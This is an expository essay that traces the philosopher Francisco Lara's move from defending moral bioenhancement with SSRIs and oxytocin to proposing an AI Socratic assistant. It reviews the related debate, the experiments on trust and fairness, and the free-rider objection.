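# Francisco Lara's path from moral bioenhancement to AI-based moral enhancement

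## The debate on moral bioenhancement and where Lara entered it

Moral enhancement means deliberately making people morally better in their judgement, motives or conduct. Parents and teachers have always tried to do this. Since about 2008, philosophers have debated a newer form, moral bioenhancement, which would act on the body or brain, for example with drugs or electrical stimulation. Francisco Lara, a moral philosopher at the University of Granada, entered the debate as a supporter, arguing in 2016 that ethics would require using safe drugs for moral improvement. By 2019, he and the philosopher Jan Deckers called it reckless to defend such interventions, even voluntary ones. Instead, they proposed an artificial intelligence that questions people about their moral reasoning, as Socrates did.

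Moral enhancement can target a person's motives or their reasoning. A drug that strengthens sympathy or reduces aggression acts on motives. A course in logic or a pill that sharpens attention acts on reasoning, and will improve someone morally only if clearer thinking leads to better choices. Old and new methods can serve either aim; a novel, for example, can make its reader more compassionate. The handbook chapter *Moral Neuroenhancement* (2017) takes a related distinction from the philosopher G. Owen Schaefer. Direct enhancement aims at particular ideas, motives or behaviours, while indirect enhancement tries to make people more reliable at reaching the right ones, without specifying in advance what those are.

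The same chapter gives a reason for caution about boosting any single feeling. Empathy exhausts grief counsellors until they do their jobs badly, and it leads donors to help one child they can picture while ignoring a larger number they cannot. On this view, a better person can tell when empathy should guide action and can hold it back when it should not, which takes more than increased empathy.

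### Persson and Savulescu's argument

In 2008 Ingmar Persson, of the University of Gothenburg, and Julian Savulescu, of Oxford, published the article that set the terms of the debate. Their argument starts from evolution. As they retell it in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), people lived for nearly all of human history in groups small enough for everyone to know everyone, with tools that could affect only their immediate surroundings, and human moral psychology adapted to those conditions. People still care far more about the near future and about those close to them than about distant strangers. *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Moral Bioenhancement* adds nepotism and xenophobia to the tendencies that fit the modern world badly.

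Technology has since increased the harm people can do. In the middle of the twentieth century, a few states acquired the power to destroy the world with nuclear weapons. Persson and Savulescu expect that perhaps millions of people will acquire comparable power this century through biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or cyberterrorism. The danger is greater because harming is easier than helping. Almost any driver could kill a dozen people today by driving into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save a dozen. Persson and Savulescu compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if one card is removed and stands only if nearly all of them stay in place. The worst case is what they call Ultimate Harm, an act that makes worthwhile life on the planet impossible for ever. If even a tiny fraction of a huge population wants to kill on a large scale, some of those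 people will sooner or later have the means.

Persson and Savulescu argue against relying on education because moral progress since Confucius, Buddha and Socrates has been small compared with technological progress, despite all the teaching. They attribute this to a lack of motivation, since a person can know what is right and still lack a drive strong enough to overcome selfishness or hostility to outsiders.

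Persson and Savulescu do not expect politics to fill the gap either. According to *Book Review* in the journal *Humana.Mente*, they worry in *Unfit for the Future* (2012) that liberal democracies are large targets for terrorism and find it harder to keep watch over dangerous knowledge as it spreads. Climate change poses a different problem because it calls for sacrifices by individuals and whole nations. Sotala (2012) notes in *Book review* that people make sacrifices out of a sense of fairness, but they do so for people they know. An elected government can hardly demand more than such voters will accept. Persson and Savulescu therefore think it unlikely that moral education and social reform alone will work fast enough.

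In the last step of their argument, Persson and Savulescu turn to medicine. They take the core moral dispositions to be altruism and a sense of justice, and argue that because both have a biological basis, biomedical treatment should in principle be able to affect them. As evidence of that basis, they cite evolutionary history, similarities between identical twins, and the claim that women are generally more altruistic than men. The claim about women is weak evidence, since societies also bring up girls and boys differently. A trait can also have a biological basis even if no drug improves it. Persson and Savulescu conceded in 2008 that such treatment was possible "only to a very small extent", and in 2011 that finding it might take too long.

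Persson and Savulescu nevertheless wrote in 2008 that "safe, effective moral enhancement would be compulsory". The case for compulsion is that if people may refuse, the morally worst will be the first to do so. The philosophers Antonio Diéguez and Blanca Rodríguez raised that difficulty with Savulescu in a 2019 interview, *Entrevista a Julian Savulescu*. He replied that he and Persson had defended a programme of research, and that nobody yet knew how practicable the results would be. But he still thought coercion could be justifiable if an intervention was effective enough, the loss of freedom and well-being was small, and the benefits were large and certain.

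### Harris and the freedom to fall

The best-known reply came from John Harris, a bioethicist at Manchester who had long supported other kinds of human enhancement. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) argues that the reliable methods are already in use: upbringing, education, wide reading, and practice in imagining being on the receiving end of one's own conduct. He adds cognitive enhancement, meaning anything that improves thinking in general. His main example is racism. He says that an aversion to a racial group, unlike a fear of spiders, usually rests on false beliefs, which evidence can correct. He credits education, public disapproval and legislation with a dramatic reduction in racism over the past century.

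Harris takes his objection about freedom from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that there has to be room for choice between knowing the good and doing it. Since "there is no virtue in doing what you must", he thinks virtue requires the possibility of doing wrong.

Persson and Savulescu answer with a dilemma. If people can be free even though their choices are fully determined, a drug merely changes which choice is determined, and the person who takes it is as free as someone who was born kind. If freedom instead requires choices to be partly undetermined, no drug can guarantee good conduct, and people remain free to do wrong. This reply works well for someone who takes a drug to help them do what they already believe is right, but less well for compulsion. A state that changes a citizen's motives against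 their will has taken something from them, even if their later actions are free in both senses.

Harris also doubts that any drug could be precise enough. Strong aversions are part of a decent moral life, and a treatment that dulled hostility to strangers might also dull the anger people rightly feel at a torturer. He reads Persson and Savulescu as wanting to delay cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement is ready, and worries that people would meanwhile die of things that faster science could have prevented. Persson and Savulescu deny wanting a delay and say they want both kinds of research at once.

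His most damaging objection is that if one malevolent person with a virus is enough for catastrophe, a treatment that merely reduces malevolence leaves the danger in place, even if everybody takes it. Persson and Savulescu reply that they called moral enhancement necessary for removing the danger, but never sufficient. That is fair, but it leaves them with a much weaker case for treating whole populations as a defence against terrorism. Climate change suits their argument better, because small improvements in many people would add up.

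Persson and Savulescu have the stronger argument on weakness of will. Harris himself admits that people are "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should, and more knowledge seems unlikely to help someone who already knows what to do. Persson and Savulescu also doubt that correcting beliefs is enough to end racism, and point to the violence in the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. In a later exchange, Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, distinguishes improving morality from merely making people more motivated to be moral, since a strongly motivated person with bad moral views may do more damage than a lazy one.

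### What the drug experiments found

The debate matters more if drugs can affect moral behaviour. As evidence that they can, supporters pointed to oxytocin, a hormone and neurotransmitter involved in bonding, and to serotonin, another chemical messenger in the brain.

*Oxytocin increases trust in humans* (Kosfeld, Heinrichs and colleagues, 2005) reports the best-known oxytocin experiment. Male students in Zurich took one dose of oxytocin or a placebo through the nose and, 50 minutes later, played a game for real money. An investor and an anonymous trustee each began with 12 units. The investor could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 units, which the experimenters tripled, and the trustee then decided how much to send back. Of the 29 investors on oxytocin, 13 (45%) sent all 12 units, compared with 6 of the 29 (21%) on placebo, and the average transfer was 17% higher with oxytocin. In a second experiment,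 with 61 men, a random mechanism replaced the trustee, and oxytocin made no difference. The researchers concluded that oxytocin affects trust in people but not the general willingness to take risks.

Two details weaken the result as evidence for moral enhancement. The main comparison gave a p-value of 0.029 on a one-sided test; a two-sided test would roughly double that, putting it above the usual threshold of 0.05. More importantly, trustees on oxytocin returned no more money than trustees on placebo. The trustees are the players who face the moral test in this game, since they must decide whether to honour someone else's trust when they could earn more by cheating.

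In 2010 Carsten De Dreu and colleagues tested how far any such goodwill extends. In three double-blind experiments, men took oxytocin or a placebo and made decisions with financial consequences for themselves, their own group and a competing group. Oxytocin increased trust and cooperation within the group, but it also increased defensive aggression towards the competing group, though not unprovoked attack. *The Role of Oxytocin and Vasopressin in People with Borderline Personality Disorder*, a 2024 review, reports a later meta-analysis in which oxytocin raised trust in members of one's own group and had no effect on trust in outsiders. This pattern is awkward for Persson and Savulescu because they want to correct a morality made for small groups, and a drug that strengthens loyalty to the group could make that fault worse.

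The serotonin research used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. *Association Between Polymorphism (5-HTTLPR) of the Serotonin Transporter Gene and Behavioral Response* notes that people often refuse offers of 30% or less. In 2008 Molly Crockett and colleagues temporarily lowered serotonin in healthy volunteers by depleting tryptophan, which the body uses to make it. The volunteers then refused more of the unfair offers but no more of the fair ones. The manipulation changed their conduct without changing their mood or their judgement of which offers were fair.

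Raising serotonin has given less consistent results. *Tryptophan supplementation and the response to unfairness in healthy volunteers* (Cerit, Schuur and colleagues, 2015) reports that a single dose of citalopram, an SSRI antidepressant that makes more serotonin available in the brain, lowered the refusal rate. But when Cerit and colleagues gave 47 volunteers either 2.8 grams of tryptophan a day or a placebo for six days, they found no significant effect, and the trend was the opposite of what they had expected. By contrast, *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* describes a study in which two weeks of citalopram made people less selfish in a cooperation game.

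It is also unclear whether accepting an unfair offer is a moral improvement. Someone who accepts one may be less vindictive, but refusing means giving up money to punish unfairness, and cooperative societies depend partly on people who are willing to do that.

### How the oxytocin findings have fared

The trust result was the one supporters could quote most easily, but later studies have cast doubt on it over the past twenty years. *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* reports that a 2015 review counted six failures to replicate it. Ernst Fehr, the senior researcher on the original experiment, then helped run a much larger test with hypotheses registered in advance. In *Oxytocin and Trust*, Declerck, Boone and colleagues (2020) describe testing 677 men in Magdeburg and Antwerp. Some players met in groups of eight before the game, roughly as in 2005, while others stayed anonymous throughout. Oxytocin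 did not increase trust among those who had met. The team noticed an effect among anonymous players with a low general disposition to trust, but they had not predicted it and advised caution.

Two groups have since followed up that hint, with different results. In *Oxytocin, individual differences, and trust game behavior*, Kroll, Schruers and colleagues (2023) planned a replication to look for people especially sensitive to the drug. They found no evidence of an increase in trust among their 211 participants. They then pooled their data with part of the 2020 sample, for a total of 532 people, and concluded that any effect was too small to interest most laboratories and did not depend on how trusting people were to begin with.

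In *Oxytocin increases trust in humans with a low disposition to trust*, Vogt, Bengart and colleagues (2025) recruited only men who had scored low on trust and kept the game strictly anonymous. Among the 359 participants, those given oxytocin entrusted about 15% more money, and the estimate rose to 16.9% when 219 low-trusting men from an earlier study were added. The study appeared in *PNAS* in August 2026. The University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust* presents it as robust evidence for a selective effect and as evidence against a general one.

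The difference in recruitment may explain the disagreement, since a study of only distrustful men is more likely to detect an effect confined to them, but it is too early to be sure. Even if the effect is real, a single dose makes some distrustful men more willing to hand money to a stranger in a laboratory. This is much narrower than the increase in altruism and sense of justice that Persson and Savulescu hoped to produce in whole populations.

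### Lara's starting point

Lara came to this debate from moral theory. He dates the start of his research to 1991, with a doctoral thesis on consequentialism and personal values. Consequentialism is the view that the right action is the one with the best outcome, usually with everyone's good counted equally. This has long been hard to reconcile with the special concern people have for their friends, families and own projects. Lara published a book on that conflict in 1995 and later wrote articles on whether a consequentialist can be loyal and whether the theory is a morality for saints. He also worked in applied ethics, on animals, embryonic stem cells and the killing of civilians in war. From 2013 to 2016 he led a project, funded by the Spanish government, on the ethics and politics of biomedical human enhancement. A philosopher with this training will tend to judge a moral drug by its results,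 and has less reason than Harris to object to the method itself. He will also recognise the partiality that Persson and Savulescu complain of, since he spent years asking how much of it morality should allow.

The debate on moral bioenhancement had reached Spanish philosophy by the time the project began. In *¿Es la biomejora moral un imperativo ético?*, Cortina Orts (2013) asked whether moral bioenhancement is an ethical imperative and weighed the merits and limits of the proposals. In 2016, Lara published *El imperativo ético de la mejora moral* ("The ethical imperative of moral enhancement"), whose title turns Cortina's question into a statement. Herrera Guevara (2022), in *El biomejoramiento moral y su relación con la ética y la justicia*, agrees with Persson and Savulescu about the dangers but rejects their remedy, arguing that a liberal state may enforce principles of justice but should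 not force citizens to be good.

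## 2016 and 2017: Lara defends moral drugs and finds their limits

Between November 2016 and September 2017, Lara published three articles on moral drugs. In the first, he argued that ethics requires using them once they are safe, but by the third he had found an objection he could not answer.

### The case for a requirement

In *The ethical imperative of moral enhancement*, Lara, writing as Lara Sánchez (2016), defends using SSRIs to reduce aggression and encourage cooperation, and oxytocin to increase empathy. He calls their safe use "exigible", meaning that it can be morally required as well as permitted.

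Lara first argues from consistency. Parents, teachers, priests, charities and governments all try to make people more generous, and he thinks they rarely succeed, given how few people volunteer and how much inequality, corruption and crime remains. If a harmless drug could do this faster and more cheaply, anyone who shares their goal would need a reason to reject the drug. His evidence against education is thin, since nobody knows how much worse people would behave without it, but his argument only requires that education leave room for improvement.

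That makes the drugs permissible. To argue that they are also required, Lara adopts Persson and Savulescu's argument that human morality evolved for small groups and copes badly with global dangers. He writes that large numbers of victims block people's altruism, so a famine among millions troubles them less than one person asking for help at the door. They also feel less responsible for what they allow than for what they cause. He doubts that education can change dispositions this old. The argument depends on his stated premise that the consequences of actions and omissions matter a great deal, especially when many people suffer or die. Someone who gives more weight to rights could accept all his factual claims and still reject the requirement.

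Lara firmly requires that the drugs not damage health and that doctors or educators correct any morally harmful side effects. He is less firm about consent. He says he has assumed all along that enhancement would be voluntary, but that this could become problematic if leaving some people unenhanced did enormous harm. He never describes a compulsory programme, though he goes on to answer objections to "obligatory" use.

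People made less aggressive by SSRIs might fail to defend a victim. Lara would reserve the drugs for people who cannot control violent impulses. Even if everyone took them, he thinks the gain in peace would outweigh the loss in rare emergencies. After all, nobody proposes making placid people more aggressive in case of an emergency.

Free riders are another problem. If only volunteers take a drug that makes them cooperative, selfish people will feel less pressure to return favours. In 2016 Lara thought the right dose would solve this, because SSRIs would also strengthen the sense of justice and make people refuse unfair treatment. However, he misreports the evidence he cites, Molly Crockett's 2008 experiment with the ultimatum game. Crockett's volunteers rejected more unfair offers after she had lowered their serotonin, not after taking an SSRI, as Lara reports. On that evidence, a drug that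 raises serotonin could make people more tolerant of unfair shares, and so easier to exploit.

### Correcting empathy

Oxytocin worried Lara more because in some experiments it had increased people's favouritism towards their own group. He did not want to give up on empathy, which he calls the prototype of morality because it takes people beyond their own point of view. He proposed combining the drug with what he calls cognitive and reflective correctors. He thought people should approve or disapprove of kinds of action, regardless of whom the action affects. They should also remind themselves that strangers have beliefs and emotions as complex as their own, be ready to justify caring about some individuals and not others, and learn enough about outsiders to imagine their state of mind accurately.

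In one paragraph of the article, Lara presents artificial intelligence as another way to make up for the faults of the drugs. He takes his description of the technology from a 2015 chapter by Savulescu and Hannah Maslen. Devices built into the brain would process data from sensors and warn people when tiredness, hunger, noise or hormone levels might be distorting their judgement. Computers could also advise people on how to act consistently with their own values, or point out a prejudice or something they had overlooked.

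The correctors create a difficulty that Lara does not discuss. People who can already examine their own biases in this way have less need of the drug, and those who cannot may become more partisan by taking it. Combining the drug with the correctors would work best for people who judge fairly but feel too little. That group is much smaller than the whole populations whose failings make the drugs an imperative.

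### Identity, autonomy and education

Lara then considers three ways a moral drug might alienate people from themselves. The first is a loss of identity. He replies that people form their character through experience rather than being born with a fixed one they must keep for life, and that someone who takes a drug after concluding that they ought to change is continuing that process. This is a good answer for volunteers, but it fails for the obligatory use he is supposed to be defending, since a person under compulsion may not have concluded that they ought to change.

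The second objection is that enhanced people would become puppets of whoever designed the treatment. Lara answers with a comparison to education that he credits to the philosopher R. H. Dees. Moral education also changes people from outside, and it doesn't always work through argument, even when the aim is for pupils to think for themselves. He sees education and drugs as different but comparable ways of helping people overcome limits in their thinking and motivation, so that they can act on the values they would reach through careful, independent deliberation.

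The third worry is that people would become so devoted to the common good that they had no life of their own. Drawing on his earlier work on consequentialism, Lara Sánchez argues that a world in which everyone constantly calculated how to do the most good would be monotonous and poor in rewarding experiences, so it would not be the best world even by the standard of doing the most good. He adds that the drugs would produce dispositions, which an enhanced person could still act against, just as a naturally kind person sometimes acts unkindly.

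### Three requisites and four cases

By 2017 Lara thought the debate had become a contest between enthusiasts who ignored the complexity of the brain and conservatives who distrusted any interference with it. In *Ethical Requisites for Neuroenhancement of Moral Motivation*, Lara (2017) proposes judging each treatment separately. He considers only moral motivation, meaning the influence that people's judgements of right and wrong have on them. He says in a footnote that he leaves out treatments that improve only the abilities needed for deliberation because they would have "limited efficiency", given the prominent part that recent research assigns to motives in moral decisions. This remark is hard to reconcile with the questioning assistant he proposed two years later.

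Moral theories disagree about what a good motive is, so Lara looks for minimum requirements that all the main theories could accept. He arrives at three:

- Impartial perspective: the treatment should help people who are free from some profound harm to make decisions after imagining themselves in the place of those who suffer it.
- Fewer extreme harms: the treatment should lead to fewer situations in which many people are profoundly harmed.
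- Self-determination: the treatment should respect the person's autonomy and identity.

He adds safety as a fourth requirement, which he does not count as an ethical one.

Utilitarians will accept the second requisite at once, since they judge everything by its effect on well-being. Deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong even when they produce good results, are harder to persuade. Lara points out that most of them make an exception for catastrophes, and quotes the deontologist Charles Fried, who grants that killing one innocent person might be right if it saved a whole nation. Savulescu, who read a draft, objected to the first requisite, asking whether a sadist could imagine a victim's pain and still be a sadist. Lara concedes that imagination does not guarantee pity but still calls it "a great step forward", though for a sadist it might not be. Lara also admits that he left the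 word "profound" vague to make agreement easier, so supporters of the different theories may disagree again as soon as someone tries to measure it.

He then applies the requisites to four imagined people. One of them, Ann, is a professor of moral philosophy who knows what she ought to do but keeps giving in to self-interest. She takes a drug that curbs her impulsiveness, and later switches to electrical stimulation through electrodes on her scalp. Lara thinks she meets all three requisites, because the treatment helps her follow impartial principles she has already chosen. But her case depends on her having good principles, and Lara notes that the same treatment could help a criminal suppress an impulse to help someone in pain.

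Paul starts fights under stress and has been to court for it. Psychological treatment helps only a little, so he takes SSRIs and then tries stimulation of the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain. He also passes, because he wanted to be rid of his anger and being less angry makes him better able to consider other people's suffering.

Peter comes from a family devoted to good causes, but he always finds an excuse not to join in. He takes oxytocin, and Lara's verdict on the drug is mixed. It may make Peter more generous, but it may also make him favour his own group, which would fail the first requisite. It may also lead him to trust people he should be wary of, which could let free riders cause more misery and so fail the second.

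Andrea is herself a free rider who breaks contracts and accepts help with no intention of returning it. When people begin to avoid her and she gets into legal trouble, she asks for SSRIs to strengthen her sense of fairness. Lara thinks she satisfies the first two requisites, because a fairer person will cooperate more and care more about people who are badly off. He relies partly on the same misreading of Crockett's experiment, but he also cites separate studies of sharing and cooperation.

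Lara needs a longer argument about self-determination for Peter and Andrea, because their treatments would change what they care about. He repeats his comparison with education, but now calls moral education a process of indoctrination that sometimes uses oversimplification, deceit or punishment. He argues that an adult who chooses a drug may even end up more autonomous than a child whose educators chose for them.

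The comparison does show that an outside influence can leave a person autonomous, but it is harder to settle whether a drug is the same kind of influence as a lesson. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, describes Robert Sparrow's argument that the two differ because teacher and pupil meet as moral equals, while someone who reshapes another person biologically treats that person as an object. This objection is strongest against a state that medicates its citizens, and weaker in the case of Peter and Andrea, who ask for their own treatment. But a pupil can also dispute what a teacher says, whereas oxytocin acts on Peter without presenting any claim he could dispute.

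Although the results are mostly favourable, Lara advises delay. Doctors would need to know the threshold above which more empathy becomes favouritism or gullibility for each patient, since the effects of oxytocin vary with social ability and stress. He compares this with medical treatments that work only when doctors tailor them to the individual. Medical research continues despite that difficulty, and he thinks research on moral enhancement should too.

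Robert T. Hall, of the Autonomous University of Querétaro in Mexico, replied in the same journal with *Neuro-Enhancement Research*. He suggests reading the three requisites casuistically, as guides for reasoning from one case to another. He also wants to include the principle of precaution as a moral and legal guideline for research. This goes further than Lara, who wanted caution in using the treatments but encouraged research into them.

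### From therapy to enhancement

In the third article, *Oxytocin, Empathy and Human Enhancement*, Lara (2017) examines oxytocin alone. He no longer asks whether moral enhancement is a duty, only whether people may choose it. He argues from medical practice that people would accept oxytocin as a treatment for a serious lack of empathy if it improved the well-being of everyone affected and the patient consented. To be consistent, they must also accept it for people with ordinary empathy on the same two conditions.

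The argument fails if therapy and enhancement differ in a morally important way, but Lara denies that they do. He borrows an example from the philosopher Norman Daniels, in which two children are equally short, one because of an illness and the other because of short parents. Both face the same disadvantages, so Lara sees no reason to give growth hormone to the first child and refuse it to the second. The example supports his claim about need but is less relevant to risk, because a patient with a severe deficit has more to gain from an uncertain drug than someone whose empathy is normal.

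Lara also answers Harris, who thinks good reasons matter more to morality than feelings do. Lara quotes David Hume's remark that reason is "perfectly inert", meaning that knowing what is right does not move anyone to do it. Like Persson and Savulescu, he points to weakness of will, and he adds that emotions such as racial aversion can corrupt moral decisions.

Hume's point shows that moral action needs some emotion, but the emotion need not be empathy. The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues that anger at wrongdoing and guilt about one's own are enough. Lara replies that children need empathy to develop these feelings and to understand why hurting someone is worse than breaking a rule of etiquette. He points to psychopaths, who some studies suggest cannot tell moral rules from rules of etiquette, though he admits that the findings are inconclusive. Even if he is right about children, it does not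 follow that adults who developed normally need more empathy than they have.

### The objection he could not answer

Lara regards favouritism as a serious objection but thinks the cognitive correctors can deal with it. He calls the free-rider objection "unassailable". A referee had suggested replying that if more people become empathic, more of their encounters will be cooperative, so the world should improve even if some people remain selfish.

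Lara answers that besides unconditional altruists and free riders, there are reciprocal altruists, who cooperate only with people who cooperate in return. He expects the volunteers to come from this group, because unconditional altruists don't need the drug and free riders have no reason to want it. Each volunteer who becomes an unconditional altruist gives free riders another person to exploit and leaves fewer people who refuse to put up with them. Some of the remaining reciprocal altruists, angry at seeing selfishness rewarded, may become free riders themselves.

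To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose a society has 10 unconditional altruists, 60 reciprocal altruists and 30 free riders, and everyone meets everyone else once. Reciprocal altruists recognise free riders and refuse to help them, so free riders can exploit only the unconditional altruists, which gives 10 × 30 = 300 exploitable pairs. If 30 reciprocal altruists take the drug and become unconditional, the number of exploitable pairs rises to 40 × 30 = 1,200.

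Whether the extra cooperation makes up for this depends on how much reciprocal altruists already cooperated with one another. The drug adds nothing if they always did, but a great deal if each was waiting for the other to make the first move.

| Share of reciprocal pairs that already cooperated | Cooperating pairs before | Cooperating pairs after | Gain in cooperating pairs | Added exploitable pairs |
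|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 645 | 1,980 | 1,335 | 900 |
| One third | 1,235 | 2,125 | 890 | 900 |
| Two thirds | 1,825 | 2,270 | 445 | 900 |
| All | 2,415 | 2,415 | 0 | 900 |

If an exploited pair does as much harm as a cooperating pair does good, the drug is worthwhile only when fewer than about a third of the reciprocal pairs were already cooperating. Lara's argument is therefore strongest where trust is already high.

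But exploitation need not be that harmful overall. Handfield, Huang and Simpson (2016), in *Climate Change, Cooperation, and Moral Bioenhancement*, use a standard model in which the helper loses 1 and the person helped gains 4, even if that person is a free rider exploiting an altruist. With these payoffs, total welfare in the illustration rises by 2,700 even in the bottom row of the table, where the drug produces no new cooperation. The free riders gain 3,600 and everyone else together loses 900. This is unfair, but a consequentialist who only adds up benefits would have to call it an improvement. Lara's claim that everyone ends up worse off depends on his further prediction that free riders will multiply. In the bottom row, total welfare falls below its starting point once 11 of the 30 remaining reciprocal altruists become free riders.

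That prediction has some support. Handfield and colleagues had made a similar argument the year before, reasoning from evolution that greater trust creates an opening for people who exploit it. They cite surveys in which the most trusting people earn about 14% less than people with median trust and report being cheated more often. They accept that trust helps when both sides do best by cooperating and hold back only for fear that the other will not, which is roughly the situation in the top row of the table. But they worry that people often cannot tell whether they are in that situation.

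Computer simulations give Lara only partial support. In *Modeling the Social Dynamics of Moral Enhancement*, Sandberg and Fabiano (2017) simulated 100 agents that played games and could change how much weight they gave to their own and others' gains, usually by copying successful agents. A broadly cooperative population was fairly stable as long as the simulation kept removing the agents that did worst. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by not helping, the population swung between mostly cooperating and mostly defecting. Uniformly cooperative populations were vulnerable because they contained no group that resisted defectors, which fits Lara's concern about losing reciprocal altruists. But the model left out memory and reputation, which real reciprocal altruists use to protect themselves.

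Lara's objection is serious, but "unassailable" is too strong. Its weakest step is the assumption that more empathy makes people help unconditionally. The philosopher Mark Walker had already replied that the free-rider worry treats virtuous people as "meek or compliant". Someone with more empathy may feel more for a free rider's victims and be quicker to defend them. Lara had also insisted in 2016 that the drugs produce dispositions a person can act against. If so, his volunteers could still refuse to help someone who cheats them, and the number of exploitable pairs would rise by much less than 900.

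### Consent or compulsion

Lara thinks the only way to prevent free riders from profiting is to enhance everyone. Since he expects free riders to refuse, enhancement would have to be compulsory, which violates the autonomy requisite. Compulsion would also undermine his argument from therapy, which depends on the patient's consent. He concludes that using oxytocin is not wrong in itself, but that voluntary use would encourage selfishness and universal use would violate autonomy, which he is unwilling to sacrifice.

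Andrea's case complicates the claim that free riders would never volunteer for treatment. She asks for it because people have stopped cooperating with her and she is facing the consequences of breaking contracts. Her story suggests that ordinary social pressure can lead a free rider to seek treatment. It also partly supports Lara's objection, because if her neighbours had taken oxytocin first and become endlessly forgiving, she would have had less reason to seek it.

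Lara had described the free-rider problem in much the same terms in 2016, when he thought that careful dosing would solve it. By 2017 he no longer offered that solution, and he treated consent as a fixed condition, although he had once been prepared to reconsider it if the stakes were high enough. Persson and Savulescu had faced the same choice in 2008 and accepted compulsion, but Gibson (2020), in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, notes that they later moved away from it.

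Gibson also tries to escape the dilemma. He compares bad behaviour to an infection and argues that if enough people volunteered for enhancement, bad behaviour would spread less easily, and even the unenhanced would pick up better habits from others. Lara predicts the opposite, that good behaviour makes selfishness more tempting. Gibson cites research suggesting that rudeness spreads through organisations, but picking up a colleague's rudeness is different from giving up a profitable habit of cheating. He cannot say how many volunteers would be enough, and he admits that it is unclear why so many would come forward.

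## 2017 to 2023: Lara turns from changing motives to supporting reasoning

While writing his 2017 articles on moral drugs, Lara also led a project on combining such drugs with computing. It ran from 30 December 2016 to 29 December 2019 with €23,670 from the Spanish government, according to the Universidad de Granada's *Inteligencia artificial y biotecnología de mejora moral. Aspectos éticos*. The project's website, the University of Granada's *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology of Moral Enhancement*, states that drugs and devices that change moral motives work differently in different people and situations and sometimes do harm, a difficulty Lara had found with oxytocin. The researchers conjectured that better knowledge and deliberation could make up for this, and that artificial intelligence could help with both. Their main objective was to study "complementing different means of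 moral bio-enhancement with moral info-enhancement". Computers would replace the cognitive correctors Lara had proposed in 2016, while the drugs would remain part of the plan.

Savulescu was a member, and so was Deckers, who works at Newcastle University's School of Medical Education. Lara was a visiting researcher there in 2017, and he and Deckers began their article on a Socratic assistant during his stay. In November 2017 Lara was still lecturing in Querétaro on the ethical requirements for neuroenhancement, but by 2 February 2018 he was in Málaga giving a talk called "What if Siri became Socratic?"

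### The verdict of 2019

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, keep much of the case for moral drugs. They still think that education, religion and other traditional methods are slow and often ineffective, partly because biology limits how altruistic people are, a claim they support with research on twins. But they no longer accept drugs as the remedy. They list the criticisms in a single sentence: biological interventions may damage health, threaten autonomy and identity, encourage free riders if they are optional, and foster empathy that excludes outsiders.

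The only source cited for this list is Lara's 2017 article on oxytocin. That is an odd source for a case against the drug, because Lara defended oxytocin there against several objections, including the one about exclusive empathy, and conceded only the one about free riders.

Lara and Deckers add their own objection that proposals for bioenhancement are "very simplistic" because morality involves more than motivation. It may be a mistake, for example, to trust an untrustworthy person or cooperate with someone who means to take advantage. A moral person also has to interpret situations, deliberate properly and have reasons for acting. In 2017 Lara had set deliberation aside because he expected little from improving it. The objection is sound, but it only counts against using drugs alone. The Granada project originally planned for computers to guide the motives that drugs had strengthened,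 which would have met the objection.

Lara and Deckers conclude that "it is reckless to defend moral bioenhancement, even if it were voluntary", because they think nobody yet knows enough about the biology of moral behaviour or how to influence it safely. Better science could therefore overturn their verdict. It is also closer to Lara's earlier position than the word "reckless" suggests. In 2016 he had defended only safe drugs, and in 2017 he had advised against using them until doctors understood the right dose for each patient. Lara and Deckers cite no drug trials, so new evidence about the drugs does not seem to have changed his mind. But they do have an alternative that does not alter the body, and they expect it to be less dangerous and less controversial.

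With this alternative, Lara and Deckers give up direct influence on motives. They admit that artificial intelligence cannot correct the strong emotions or weak will that stop people from doing what they think is right, but they hope that good arguments will change people's feelings indirectly. Two years earlier, Lara had quoted Hume against Harris to show that reason alone does not motivate anyone to act. He had since moved closer to Harris's view without fully accepting it. In a footnote, he and Deckers say that Harris's exclusive focus on rationality and education would be deficient if, as neuroscience suggests, unconscious and non-rational processes also affect moral decisions.

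### The argument from self-determination

Over the next two years, autonomy replaced safety as Lara's main concern. Lara and Moreno (2020) write in *Technologies and Scopes of Human Bioenhancement* that using biology to make people highly motivated to do right "probably implies replacing autonomy with strict biological determinants". Their examples include raising empathy and reducing violent impulses, both of which Lara had defended in 2016. But they add that the objection depends on what one means by moral enhancement, which leaves room for biological treatments that help people deliberate.

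Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, develops the objection in full. He starts from the premise that autonomy is crucial to well-being and to being a person, so a treatment that reduces it cannot count as moral enhancement. Someone who thinks a person who stopped hurting others could be morally better despite being less autonomous would reject the argument at this first step.

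Lara uses "autonomy" differently from Harris, who means the freedom to do wrong. On that point Lara sides with Savulescu and Persson, who imagine an intelligent computer called the God Machine that lets people act freely unless their actions would cause great harm or injustice. Savulescu and Persson argue that people living under it would have fewer options but would still act freely. Their reason is that people so committed to morality that they never consider acting otherwise are no less free than people who do wrong.

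The example is convincing for people who would never attempt anything terrible, since the machine never interferes with them, but less so for a would-be murderer, whose conduct no longer follows from his own will once the machine stops him. Lara's own definition can explain the difference because it concerns a person's will, not the number of options they have. He calls this self-determination, and it requires people to identify with their values after thinking about them and to have the confidence, resolve and self-control to act on them.

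A treatment imposed by force plainly violates self-determination, and Lara calls it "inadmissible paternalism". He also gives two reasons for a stronger claim, that a treatment aimed at motives undermines self-determination even when the person consents.

One objection is that such a treatment bypasses reasoning. Lara compares it with cognitive therapy and with education "at advanced ages". Both require effort, and people can think about the changes as they happen, accept some and refuse others, or leave. Someone whose nervous system is altered to make them more altruistic has no such opportunity and becomes a "passive recipient", a phrase Lara takes from Schaefer.

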